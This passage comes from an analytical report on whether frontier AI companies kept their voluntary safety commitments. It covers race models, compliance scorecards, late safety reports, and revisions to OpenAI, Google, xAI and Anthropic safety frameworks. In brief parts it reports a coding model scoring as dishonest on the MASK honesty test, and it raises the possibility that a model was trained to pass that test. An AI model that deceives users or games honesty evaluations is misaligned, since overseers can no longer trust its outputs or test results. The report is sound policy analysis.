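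Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that firms see each other's progress only after a delay, when a model comes out. A longer delay lets a firm build a larger lead in secret, and in most of the middle range pacing fails once the delay is too long. Their earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), examines a race in which a firm that stops cannot restart. If monitoring is too weak in that race, both firms may keep racing until disaster is certain.

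Companies that expect to keep competing can use information about their rivals to check that those rivals are keeping their word. But a company that believes it is in one final race may use the same information to decide how many precautions to drop.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a numerical model of a race between three developers. Each gets the full commercial benefit of moving faster but counts only a third of the extra danger it creates. The model covers the period from AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems to AI that outperforms the best human experts.

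| Scenario | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| All three race | 75% |
| One slows to the pace of the common rule | 57% |
| A common rule slows all three | 6% |

Under the common rule, the period lasts 69 months instead of 18. A single developer that slows to the same pace reduces risk only about a quarter as much, because its rivals don't slow down as much as it does. This supports the companies' claim that acting alone achieves much less, although its reduction of 18 percentage points would still be large.

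Gan took the 75 per cent starting risk from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the starting risk is instead assumed to be 25 per cent, the gap between racing and the common rule shrinks from 69 to 21 percentage points. Gan also set the strength of commercial competition so that racing developers would spend half their computing power on research. The model is therefore more useful for showing how competition raises risk than for estimating the size of the increase.

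In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), firms race to build human-level AI when the market is above a certain size, even though they expect to be worse off if they achieve it. In the same model, having more firms shifts resources from safety to speed.

Many of these models assume that the competitors are identical, but real developers differ. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) acknowledges this kind of limit in its own model of a race between two identical players. If one company is in an assurance game and its rival is in a prisoner's dilemma, the first will expect the rival to release and will probably release as well.

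### How much money is at stake

Financial figures made public through Anthropic's plan to sell shares show the commercial pressure it faces. The company earned $17.0 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026 but made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It has also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing power, about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate.

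Some of these contracts run for years. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed to use more than $100 billion of Amazon's cloud services over ten years, and to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through 2029. SpaceX also trains models that compete with Claude, so Anthropic is paying a rival for the computers it needs to keep up. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic's customers, by contrast, can leave at any time. If Anthropic holds back a model, its bills stay the same while its customers can go elsewhere.

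Revenue grew by about 45 per cent over the third quarter, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). If all of that growth had depended on new models, launching them a month later would have cost about $2 billion in that quarter, by a rough calculation. The true figure could be lower, because existing models also win customers, or higher, if customers who left during the delay never came back.

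Anthropic could afford a loss of that size, since Mowshowitz puts its cash at $131 billion. Falling behind for longer is a bigger worry. Mowshowitz attributes the quarter's slower growth partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with its rivals'. If he is right, customers respond to model quality within months, which makes delay expensive but also means a company that releases first could lose its advantage quickly.

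Mowshowitz also reads the filing as saying that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI. A company that believes this has less reason to care about its reputation in later rounds, because the race may be over by then. He adds that Anthropic will not slow down on its own.

Anthropic's share sale also creates expectations about its revenue. PitchBook (2026) estimated that a valuation of $965 billion would require Anthropic to earn $345 billion to $450 billion in revenue in 2030, five to seven times its current rate. OpenAI has also filed confidentially for a share sale, which Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expects in 2027. SpaceX sold shares in June 2026. Google and Meta can fund AI from advertising, so they depend less on revenue from each new model.

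Anthropic has unusual protection against outside investors who might demand a release. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company must by law balance investors' financial interests against its public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. A trust whose members have no financial stake will generally choose most of the board, and the founders will hold 50.1 per cent of the votes on most other matters. But this structure does not reduce the company's computing bills or competition from rivals, and the founders may themselves believe that the company must stay at the frontier to have any influence on safety.

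### Why a good record may mean little

A company that has kept all its promises may simply have promised very little. The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* (1996). Other scholars had noticed that governments usually comply with treaties, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. Downs and colleagues replied that many treaties require little more than governments would have done anyway. They called an agreement "deep" if it requires a large change in behaviour, and argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement because governments gain more by cheating on them.

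Suppose that Halden and its rival promise only to publish a short safety report with each model. If both keep the promise, they get 1.2 each. If neither does, they get 1 each, and a company that breaks it alone gets 1.3. To keep this promise, a company has to give the next round a weight of at least 0.33, compared with 0.5 for the promise to delay. Companies that kept their promise to publish reports might therefore still break a promise to delay.

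A commitment can also require real work from a company without slowing its AI development. In September 2026, six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which calls for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee on safety. A company without an outside auditor would need to appoint one. But as Gan notes, the accord sets no limit on how fast the companies develop AI, so they could comply fully and continue at the same pace.

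In its charter, which Felstead quotes, OpenAI makes a much more demanding promise to "stop competing with and start assisting" another safety-conscious project that shares its values if that project comes close to building human-level AI first. Keeping that promise could mean giving up the race, though OpenAI would presumably decide whether the other project qualified.

To judge how demanding a promise is, one could look at what the company did before signing it and what similar companies do without signing. If they all publish safety reports anyway, a promise to publish one has probably changed little. Counting broken promises can rank companies in the wrong order. A developer that promises thirty days of testing and does twenty has broken its promise, but has tested four times as long as one that promises five days and does five.

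## How much of what was promised was done?

Since the start of 2025, four groups of researchers and campaigners have graded AI companies on their safety promises. They broadly agree about which companies did the most, but they mostly counted what companies had published, and publishing a document is far easier than holding back a finished model. The promise to publish a safety report on each new frontier model is a better test, because it applies at every major launch and outsiders can compare the report's date with the model's release date.

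### The White House promises after seventeen months

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues scored the sixteen companies that had accepted the White House commitments: the seven original signatories, eight that signed in September 2023, and Apple, which signed in July 2024. Using the commitments' own wording, they split the eight promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has outsiders red-team its models. Two researchers independently scored every company, using only what it had published by the end of 2024, and the whole team settled disagreements.

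The two researchers read the promises closely and scored whether companies had shown that they did what they promised. They initially agreed on 75.6 per cent of the 480 scores, and ambiguous wording caused much of the disagreement.

On average, the companies met 53.3 per cent of the indicators. OpenAI did best with 25 of the 30 (83.3 per cent), and Apple did worst with four (13.3 per cent). Every company reported its models' capabilities, which it would want to advertise anyway. Only OpenAI and Anthropic got credit for sharing information with the government, because they had signed agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute examine their models.

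The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft. Eleven of the sixteen scored zero, and the average was 17 per cent. (The paper also prints an average of 22.9 per cent, but that is inconsistent with the company scores it reports.) A company scored zero if it had published no evidence, whatever security it had in place. The companies promised to protect their weights but not to describe how, and a detailed description could help a thief. Some of the eleven hardly train models. Still, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each published enough to meet two of the three indicators, so other developers could probably have disclosed more without much danger.

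Companies scored highest, averaging 92.2 per cent, on helping users recognise AI-made sound and images. That average is misleading too, because many companies got full marks for making no models that produce either.

A company can also get a "yes" for a weak effort. Meta got credit for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. A year after the first companies signed, the independent researcher Zach Stein-Perlman made a similar point in Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*. The companies had promised rewards for outsiders who report flaws. Google, Microsoft and Meta offered them, but their schemes excluded problems such as jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safeguards. Stein-Perlman thought the promise was so vague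 that these schemes arguably complied with it.

### Why did the early signatories do better?

The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 per cent, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6 per cent. The first group had two more months to publish evidence, but Wang and colleagues doubt this explains much of the difference, since both had more than fifteen months. They suspect the promises fitted the first group's business better.

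Six of the seven early signatories belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for frontier developers. Those six had the six highest scores, with an average of 74.4 per cent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 per cent, level with the lowest-scoring companies in the September group. Signing early therefore seems to have made little difference in itself.

The high scorers are large developers that may have been doing much of this before they signed. Wang and colleagues could not measure this, and they recommend that future signatories report what they changed because they signed. Without such reports, even a score of 83 per cent could reflect a commitment that required little change.

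### Who published a safety framework?

In Seoul, companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the French summit of February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, reviewed the sixteen original signatories that month and found that ten, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not publicly fulfilled every part of the promise. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B−, and six companies got an F.

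Some of them caught up, and four more companies joined the commitments. Meta and xAI were among the twelve companies whose frameworks METR compared in December 2025, but Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, were not. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which uses evidence up to 3 June 2026, still recommends that Mistral and Z.ai publish a full framework. By then they were sixteen months late. This is an unusually clear violation because the promise had a date.

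Stelling and colleagues scored the content of the twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave less credit for discretionary wording than for firm commitments. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest, with 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, with 8 per cent.

These scores are low partly because the standard is high. Nuclear operators and airlines have had decades to develop their safety rules, while AI companies have had a few years. A fairer comparison is with the 54 per cent that a company would score if it copied the best existing rule on each criterion. Each of those rules is already in some company's framework, so it is hard to argue that they are all impractical.

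The researchers disclose one conflict of interest. Their organisation, SaferAI, helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third in their ranking. They also warn that they scored only the text of the frameworks. A company with strict written rules could therefore rank well even if it followed none of them.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute grades companies on much more than their promises. For its July 2026 index, seven outside reviewers gave nine companies letter grades in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance. They drew on 37 indicators and decided for themselves how much weight to give each. The institute then averaged the grades.

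The table sets the results beside the two earlier scorings. A dash means that the company was not part of the exercise.

| Company | White House indicators met (Wang and colleagues) | Safety framework score (Stelling and colleagues) | Overall grade (Future of Life Institute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 83.3% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80.0% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 76.7% | 20% | C |
| Microsoft | 73.3% | 18% | — |
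| Meta | 66.7% | 21% | D+ |
| Amazon | 66.7% | 18% | — |
| xAI | — | 16% | F |
| Mistral | — | — | F |

Google's first two scores are far apart because they measure different things. A company could meet a White House indicator just by showing that it had done something that matched the wording, but to score well on its framework it had to commit in advance to specific rules. Google left itself a lot of discretion in its framework.

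According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the institute has long pushed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. It is therefore not a neutral examiner. One of the 37 indicators is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. None of the White House or Seoul promises includes such an endorsement, so a company could keep all of them and still lose marks.

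Companies also score higher on another indicator if they complete the institute's own survey. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not complete it, and all but Alibaba failed overall. Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies that publish their weights, because their customers can add their own safety controls.

These are good reasons not to read much into the difference between a D− and an F. The top of the ranking looks more reliable, since all four groups put Anthropic or OpenAI first. But the four are not fully independent. The institute took its indicators for safety frameworks and some of the underlying evidence from SaferAI, although its own reviewers did the grading.

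### What the averages hide

Wang and colleagues made each of the 30 indicators worth 3.3 percentage points, so a company that published no safety tests for its most powerful model would lose as much as one that failed to support AI education for students and workers. Most people would consider the first failure far more serious.

A year-end score also doesn't show lateness. If a company publishes a safety report three weeks after launching a model, people use the model for three weeks without the report, but a researcher who checks in December will still give the company full credit.

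The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often cannot distinguish a company with poor practices from one that discloses little, and that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Its scores will therefore be too low for careful companies that are secretive and too high for careless ones with good paperwork.

Most importantly, none of these scores separately measures whether a company kept a promise when doing so would have seriously hurt it. A developer that held back a dangerous model for six months would earn no points for that in the White House scoring, because none of the eight promises required it. The institute's reviewers did criticise Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for weakening their promises to pause, but they considered this alongside many other factors, and Anthropic still came first.

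### A report that is due at launch

The companies promised the White House that they would "publish reports for all new significant model public releases within scope". Each report should include the results of the company's safety tests and the model's significant limitations. When more companies signed in September 2023, the White House changed the scope from models beyond the industry frontier to models more powerful than each company's own best. At Seoul, the signatories also promised to be publicly transparent about how they assess risks.

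Writing such a report is a small burden compared with delaying a model, but the company has to finish its tests first. If the report must appear on launch day, unfinished tests can delay the launch. But neither agreement sets a publication date, which matters in the first of three launches that critics singled out in 2025.

| Model | Release | Safety report | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | Six pages after 22 days, and a longer report in late June | Reinterpretation |
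| OpenAI's GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | OpenAI said that it planned none | Kept, on a narrow reading |
| xAI's Grok 4 | July 2025 | None at launch | Violation |

### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro free to the public on 25 March 2025 and published nothing about safety testing. The White House promise almost certainly covered the model. Transformer's *Google breaks its promises* pointed out that Google called the model state of the art on a wide range of benchmarks. OpenAI and Anthropic had recently warned that their models were close to being able to help people make biological weapons, so the public had reason to ask whether a stronger model could do so too.

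Google first said that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming" (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report*). The campaign group PauseAI writes in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* that Google's head of product for Gemini gave a different reason the next day, saying that the company considered this an "experimental" release.

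Google published a model card on 16 April, when it renamed the model a "preview". *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) reports that Google rejected as "inaccurate" any suggestion that it had gone back on its commitments. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the six-page card "meager". He thought Google either had not finished its safety tests or had decided to withhold the results until the model's full release. Outsiders could not tell which, so they did not know whether the public was using a model whose risks Google had not finished assessing.

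Google's best defence is that it never promised a report on the first day. It published one within weeks, and a company that releases a model in stages can reasonably save the full account for the final version. But anyone could use the model from 25 March, and the White House promise covers public releases without an exception for experiments. Google left the promise in place but reinterpreted "release" so that the launch could go ahead, much as the invented developer Halden did with its "research preview".

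Google said in its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) that it would publish a detailed technical report once per model family, after the models became generally available. The White House commitments, however, call for a report on every significant new model. Under Google's schedule, the fullest safety information would be published after people had already been using the model for months.

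Google was also slow to say who outside the company had tested the model. Nolan and Kahn asked whether the British or American government institutes had examined it, and Google did not answer. The first version of the card did not mention outside testers, according to PauseAI, and a revision on 28 April mentioned some without naming them. That August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, published by PauseAI, accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust". Google replied that it was fulfilling its commitments and that Britain's AI Security Institute had been among the testers (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*).

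PauseAI calls the months of silence an explicit violation of the Seoul promise to explain how governments take part in assessing risks. That is a natural reading, but a company could argue that the promise requires only a general explanation rather than one for each model. The lawmakers seem to have understood how much the vague wording mattered, since they asked Google to define deployment as the moment when the public can use a model and to publish its reports on a set timetable.

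### GPT-4.1

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 on 14 April 2025, through its API only (Willison, 2025, *GPT-4.1*). It said it would not publish a safety report because GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Two days later, it published a safety report with the release of o3 and o4-mini, reasoning models that did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

The White House promise that OpenAI signed covers only models beyond the industry frontier, and GPT-4.1 was not even OpenAI's best model. The Seoul text is also about frontier models. So OpenAI kept its promise as written.

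The result is still unsatisfactory. OpenAI advertised GPT-4.1 as a substantial improvement on GPT-4o, and said that paid graders preferred the websites it built 80 per cent of the time. OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o had found some risks, all below the level at which it would have considered the model unsafe to release. Kahn and Nolan observe that nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the stronger model's risks exceeded that level. A developer could release a whole series of models just below its best one without ever having to publish a report.

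### Grok 4

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a model card, although its safety framework committed it to sharing test results, as Stelling and colleagues record. xAI had not signed the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul ones. It could have argued that its framework was still a draft, since the final version appeared only in August. The Seoul promise of transparency, however, was more than a year old. Google's and OpenAI's arguments do not help xAI either, because Grok 4 was a full release of its most capable model. The verdict of violation is open to some dispute, since the Seoul text sets no deadline for reporting.

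The missing card matters more because xAI's draft framework set specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 scored above them on tests of cyberattack skill, according to Stelling and colleagues. The final August version left those thresholds out, so its readers would see no conflict between xAI's rules and the model it had released a month earlier.

### Did reporting improve?

Three launches that attracted criticism can't show how often companies publish on time. Many launches went as promised, including that of o3 and o4-mini. In two less clear cases, OpenAI published the system card for its research tool, Deep Research, weeks after releasing the tool, and Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as short as Google's. To calculate a rate, somebody would have to list every major launch with the date of its report and check what the report contained.

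By mid-2026, developers still differed widely in how much they disclosed. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers gave Anthropic a B+ for sharing information, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B−, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. These grades cover a company's public statements and dealings with regulators as well as its technical documents, so they are only a rough guide to the quality of its system cards. They also predate the flagship models of late 2026, so they can't show whether those models launched with reports. Any such reports would be weaker evidence that companies keep voluntary promises, because the law in some places then required large developers to publish safety information.

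## What happened to the companies' safety rules as models neared the limits?

A company can still sell a model if its safety report is late, but it may have to hold back a model that crosses a threshold. By the end of February 2026, OpenAI, Google and xAI had each released a model under a disputed reading of their own rules, and Anthropic had removed its promise to stop if its safeguards fell short.

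### OpenAI's clause about rivals

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and substantially revised it in April 2025. One clause lets OpenAI lower its safeguards if a less careful rival releases a similarly dangerous model. *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a critical guide by The AI Downside, dates this clause to the 2025 revision.

OpenAI published the clause while it was still relying on its models' limitations to keep them safe, so it probably did not write the clause to get a particular model released. The argument for the clause is that a safeguard does little good if anyone can get the same dangerous help from a rival's model. But one careless release could then lower the standard for every developer.

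OpenAI's conditions limit that risk, mainly by requiring it to stay more protective than the rival. If two companies had the same clause, they could not keep weakening their rules in response to each other, because only the more protective one could relax its rules, and it would have to remain more protective afterward. The weakness is that OpenAI makes the comparison itself.

OpenAI's most disputed decision under the new framework was its February 2026 release of GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first that it rated High for cyberattack ability. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against the model itself acting harmfully. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that OpenAI said at the start of its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", then acknowledged on page 29 that they might not appear to meet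 the required standard.

OpenAI argued that the framework was ambiguous and that it had meant this requirement to apply only to models that can also work autonomously for long periods. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, and the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz both concluded that the wording was clear. If they are right, OpenAI violated the framework rather than reinterpreting it. OpenAI also said that it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy, so on its reading the safeguards depend on an ability that it cannot reliably detect.

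### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024 and a second version in February 2025. The AI Downside says the company has since strengthened the rules again. The dispute at Google was about when the rules apply. Google promises new evaluations whenever an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

On 12 February 2026, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of Gemini 3 for difficult problems. The new version scored 84.6 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 per cent. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that Google had done further safety tests before the launch.

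Seven days after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro and published a separate model card for it. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If Google did the further tests, it may still have kept its promise to evaluate the model. But it had published no results for the updated version, so for that week outsiders could not tell how close the model was to Google's thresholds.

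The gap between safety rules and releases was easier to measure at xAI. The company's draft framework of February 2025 was mostly placeholders. In the August version, xAI dropped the thresholds that Grok 4 had exceeded, but committed not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test.

One week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher answers that a dishonest model may be more dangerous when it acts on a user's behalf, as coding models do, than when it only chats. xAI's reading is also hard to reconcile with an unqualified limit on deployment. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 per cent, just under the limit. That could mean the rule worked, or that xAI trained the model to pass the test.

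Meta also loosened its rules, according to the reviewers of the July 2026 index, who criticised it for weakening its promise to pause.

### Anthropic's footnote before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic's revisions are the easiest to follow, because it keeps old versions of its rules online and publishes a log of changes. This also exposes it to more criticism than a company would face if it edited its rules quietly. By July 2026 it had published nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The table lists five changes, with the reasons Anthropic gives in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

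| Date | Before | After | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model that can survive and copy itself unaided triggers stricter safeguards | It triggers more testing and faster preparation | The ability, at the level first chosen, did not need those safeguards |
| March 2025 | Define tests for the next safety level before building models at the current one | Reconsider all thresholds whenever safeguards go up a level | Dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels |
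| May 2025 | Security must cover all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state | Security need not cover any sophisticated or state-compromised insider | Theft by staff adds little to the risk from these models |
| February 2026 | No training or deployment without adequate safeguards | Company plans, plus recommendations that Anthropic will not follow alone | A lone pause could leave less careful rivals setting the pace |
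| July 2026 | Unclear whether AI's contribution counts if overall progress is not speeding up | It does not count | The threshold is meant to catch runaway improvement |

Anthropic made the May 2025 change eight days before it launched Claude Opus 4. Opus 4 was the first model to which it applied its stricter protections, known as ASL-3. It did so because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for biological weapons. The change excused the company from protecting the model's weights against its own most capable employees. Anthropic announced the change and called it a minor revision to a footnote.

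Anthropic argued that the main biological danger comes from large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, and that a jailbreak is more likely than a theft to lead to this. It added that few employees could steal the weights. The argument is reasonable but incomplete, since a single employee who stole the weights and published them would give everyone a copy without safeguards. It also didn't depend on evidence from that month, so Anthropic could have made the same case when it wrote the standard. Waiting until a launch was near made a possibly sound correction look like an attempt to avoid the standard.

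### The end of Anthropic's promise to stop

The February 2026 revision went much further. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call it the policy's most significant update yet. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised, regardless of what other developers did, not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

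Anthropic announced the new version on 24 February. Two weeks earlier, it had judged that its latest model, Claude Opus 4.6, was below the threshold for automating AI research. But it admitted that confidently ruling out this capability was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. METR, an outside assessor, then examined Anthropic's claim that the risk from such automation was very low, and its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported the claim. Anthropic therefore gave up the promise when its model was close to a threshold and it could not say precisely how close.

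Anthropic said it removed the promise because of a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". Yet Anthropic also writes that this scenario "has not yet arisen", so it removed the promise in anticipation of the problem.

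Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different argument for the change. Gallagher reports him saying that the old rules put Anthropic under "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models did not have the abilities in question. If a company must stop when it finds a danger, it has a reason not to find one. Karnofsky does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable judgements under this pressure, but OpenAI's treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex suggests how a company might respond to it.

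Anthropic has replaced the promise with public safety goals, which it says "are not hard commitments", and a risk report published every three to six months. In each report, it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy normally approve the report. If the case for going ahead depends largely on rivals' models being dangerous anyway, the board and the trust that will choose most board members must also approve it.

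### When rivals' conduct decides

The new policy does contain some conditional promises to delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that Anthropic concludes have crossed its threshold for automating AI research.

| What Anthropic has evidence of | What it promises |
|---|---|
| No competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
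| Every competitor that has, or will soon have, such a model can make that argument | Match or exceed their risk reduction, and delay until it does |
| A competitor has a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

Neither of the first two promises applies if even one competitor is close behind and careless, or if the evidence is unclear. Anthropic expects that it will often lack enough information. With several developers near the frontier, these two situations are probably the most common.

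OpenAI and Anthropic therefore handle uncertainty in opposite ways. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place unless it finds that a rival has released a dangerous model, while Anthropic's duty to delay begins only when it has strong evidence about its competitors. In the assurance game, where both companies would rather wait, a rule like Anthropic's leads to release whenever the companies cannot see enough of each other's work. However, it might encourage rivals to show that they are being careful, which Anthropic gives as one of its aims.

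The company can also pause when no rule requires it. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, said on 30 November 2026 that it had paused the general release of new advanced models.

### A threshold met in a share filing

Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research has become the clearest test of its new policy. Under the July version, a company can cross it in two ways. The first is to have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is to "observe or expect" AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automated research plausibly responsible for much of the increase and further acceleration likely.

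Doubling the rate means fitting two years of normal progress into one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of the methods each normally triple in a year, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, the gain in one year would be 9 × 9 = 81 times. Making researchers twice as productive would not necessarily double the rate, since doubling effort does not always double results.

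Anthropic wrote in its August risk report that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, which saw an unredacted version, calculated from Anthropic's private figures that the factor was 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they had not.

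The next news came in the documents for Anthropic's share sale. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compares three versions of one paragraph:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened. It also stated that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.
- On 2 November, it admitted that it had missed such an acceleration in the past. It wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and that it was considering updates to its policy.
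- On 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. The sentence about current models was gone.

The day before this last filing, Anthropic had written in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that it did not think the model met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The statements are compatible because the system card assessed a single model, while the filing gave a forecast. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a reader who followed the company's safety pages but not its financial filings could have missed the news.

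Outsiders also can't check the forecast. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from sharing its predictions for future models, on the grounds that the predictions could help other developers move faster. The filing does not identify those models or give a date.

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic could not have trained or deployed a model with catastrophic potential until it had adequate safeguards. Under the current policy, meeting the threshold commits it to do ambitious security research, log all critical development work, systematically check how its models behave, and publish risk reports with outside review, but not to stop training or deployment.

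In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expected a developer whose model technically crossed a threshold, but seemed harmless, to change the threshold or find another way to ignore it. Anthropic instead declared the threshold met, even though its July revision had narrowed the definition. This supports Karnofsky's argument that a company will be more candid about danger when candour does it less harm. But a threshold is also less useful if crossing it doesn't require anyone to stop.

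### Learning or retreat?

Critics considered these changes predictable. In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht wrote that scaling policies "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient", because developers depend on investors and computing suppliers who would not tolerate expensive restraint. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions.

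Defenders of the change reply that Anthropic never promised to keep its rules whatever happened. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the new version, points out that the company always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. It concedes that readers could easily have thought otherwise. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, favours slowing AI development but argues that halting it is infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He also says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

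The companies are right that the early rules were partly guesses. In 2024, for example, Anthropic dropped its fixed list of tests because its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve each one in advance. This change reflected what it had learned, and keeping outdated tests just to follow the policy's wording would make nobody safer. But the same defence does not work well for the February 2026 revision, because competition was not new. Anthropic had rivals when it wrote its first policy in 2023, and it had already allowed itself to depart from its rules if they did not adopt similar ones.

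The timing of a change is the easiest evidence to check. OpenAI wrote its clause on rivals before it had a model to apply it to, while Anthropic changed its footnote about insiders eight days before a launch. A late change can be justified, because companies learn most about a threshold when a model approaches it. But the company should be able to point to something it has just learned, such as a test result. Anthropic's published reason for changing the footnote included no such finding.

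If the first rules were honest guesses, some would have been too strict and others too lax, so revisions should loosen some and tighten others. Anthropic did both. It tightened its rules by adding a threshold for AI research in 2024 and one for helping state weapons programmes in 2025, and by letting its trust demand outside reviews in April 2026. But these additions mostly covered abilities that its models had not yet reached or gave outsiders more to read, while the changes of May 2025 and February 2026 loosened requirements that it was about to face.

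A company that drops a safeguard can still reduce the same risk in another way, and Anthropic has delivered some of what it promised in place of its old rules. It aimed, by January 2027, to be at least as good at finding ways around its biological safeguards as all the outsiders in its bug-bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* report that it met this goal in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. If Anthropic's own assessment is correct, this is a real improvement that makes misuse harder. It does not replace a promise to stop, which was meant for the case in which such safeguards are not good enough.

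Approval from an independent body would be the strongest evidence that a rule change reflects learning, because that body, unlike the company, would not gain from a looser rule. Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy after consulting the trust, which cannot veto them. Outside assessors may comment on a risk report, but Anthropic does not need their consent to change the rules. METR has already disagreed with Anthropic in public while having access to private data, so it could presumably also judge whether a proposed change was justified.

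On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed the July version as current. That version suggests adding earlier thresholds that are easier to measure and carry milder requirements. If Anthropic adds them in the next revision and keeps the duties it has just triggered, the argument that it changes its rules because of what it learns will be stronger. If it raises the threshold again or drops those duties, critics will have a second example of a rule that changed once it began to constrain the company.

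## When did companies hold a model back?

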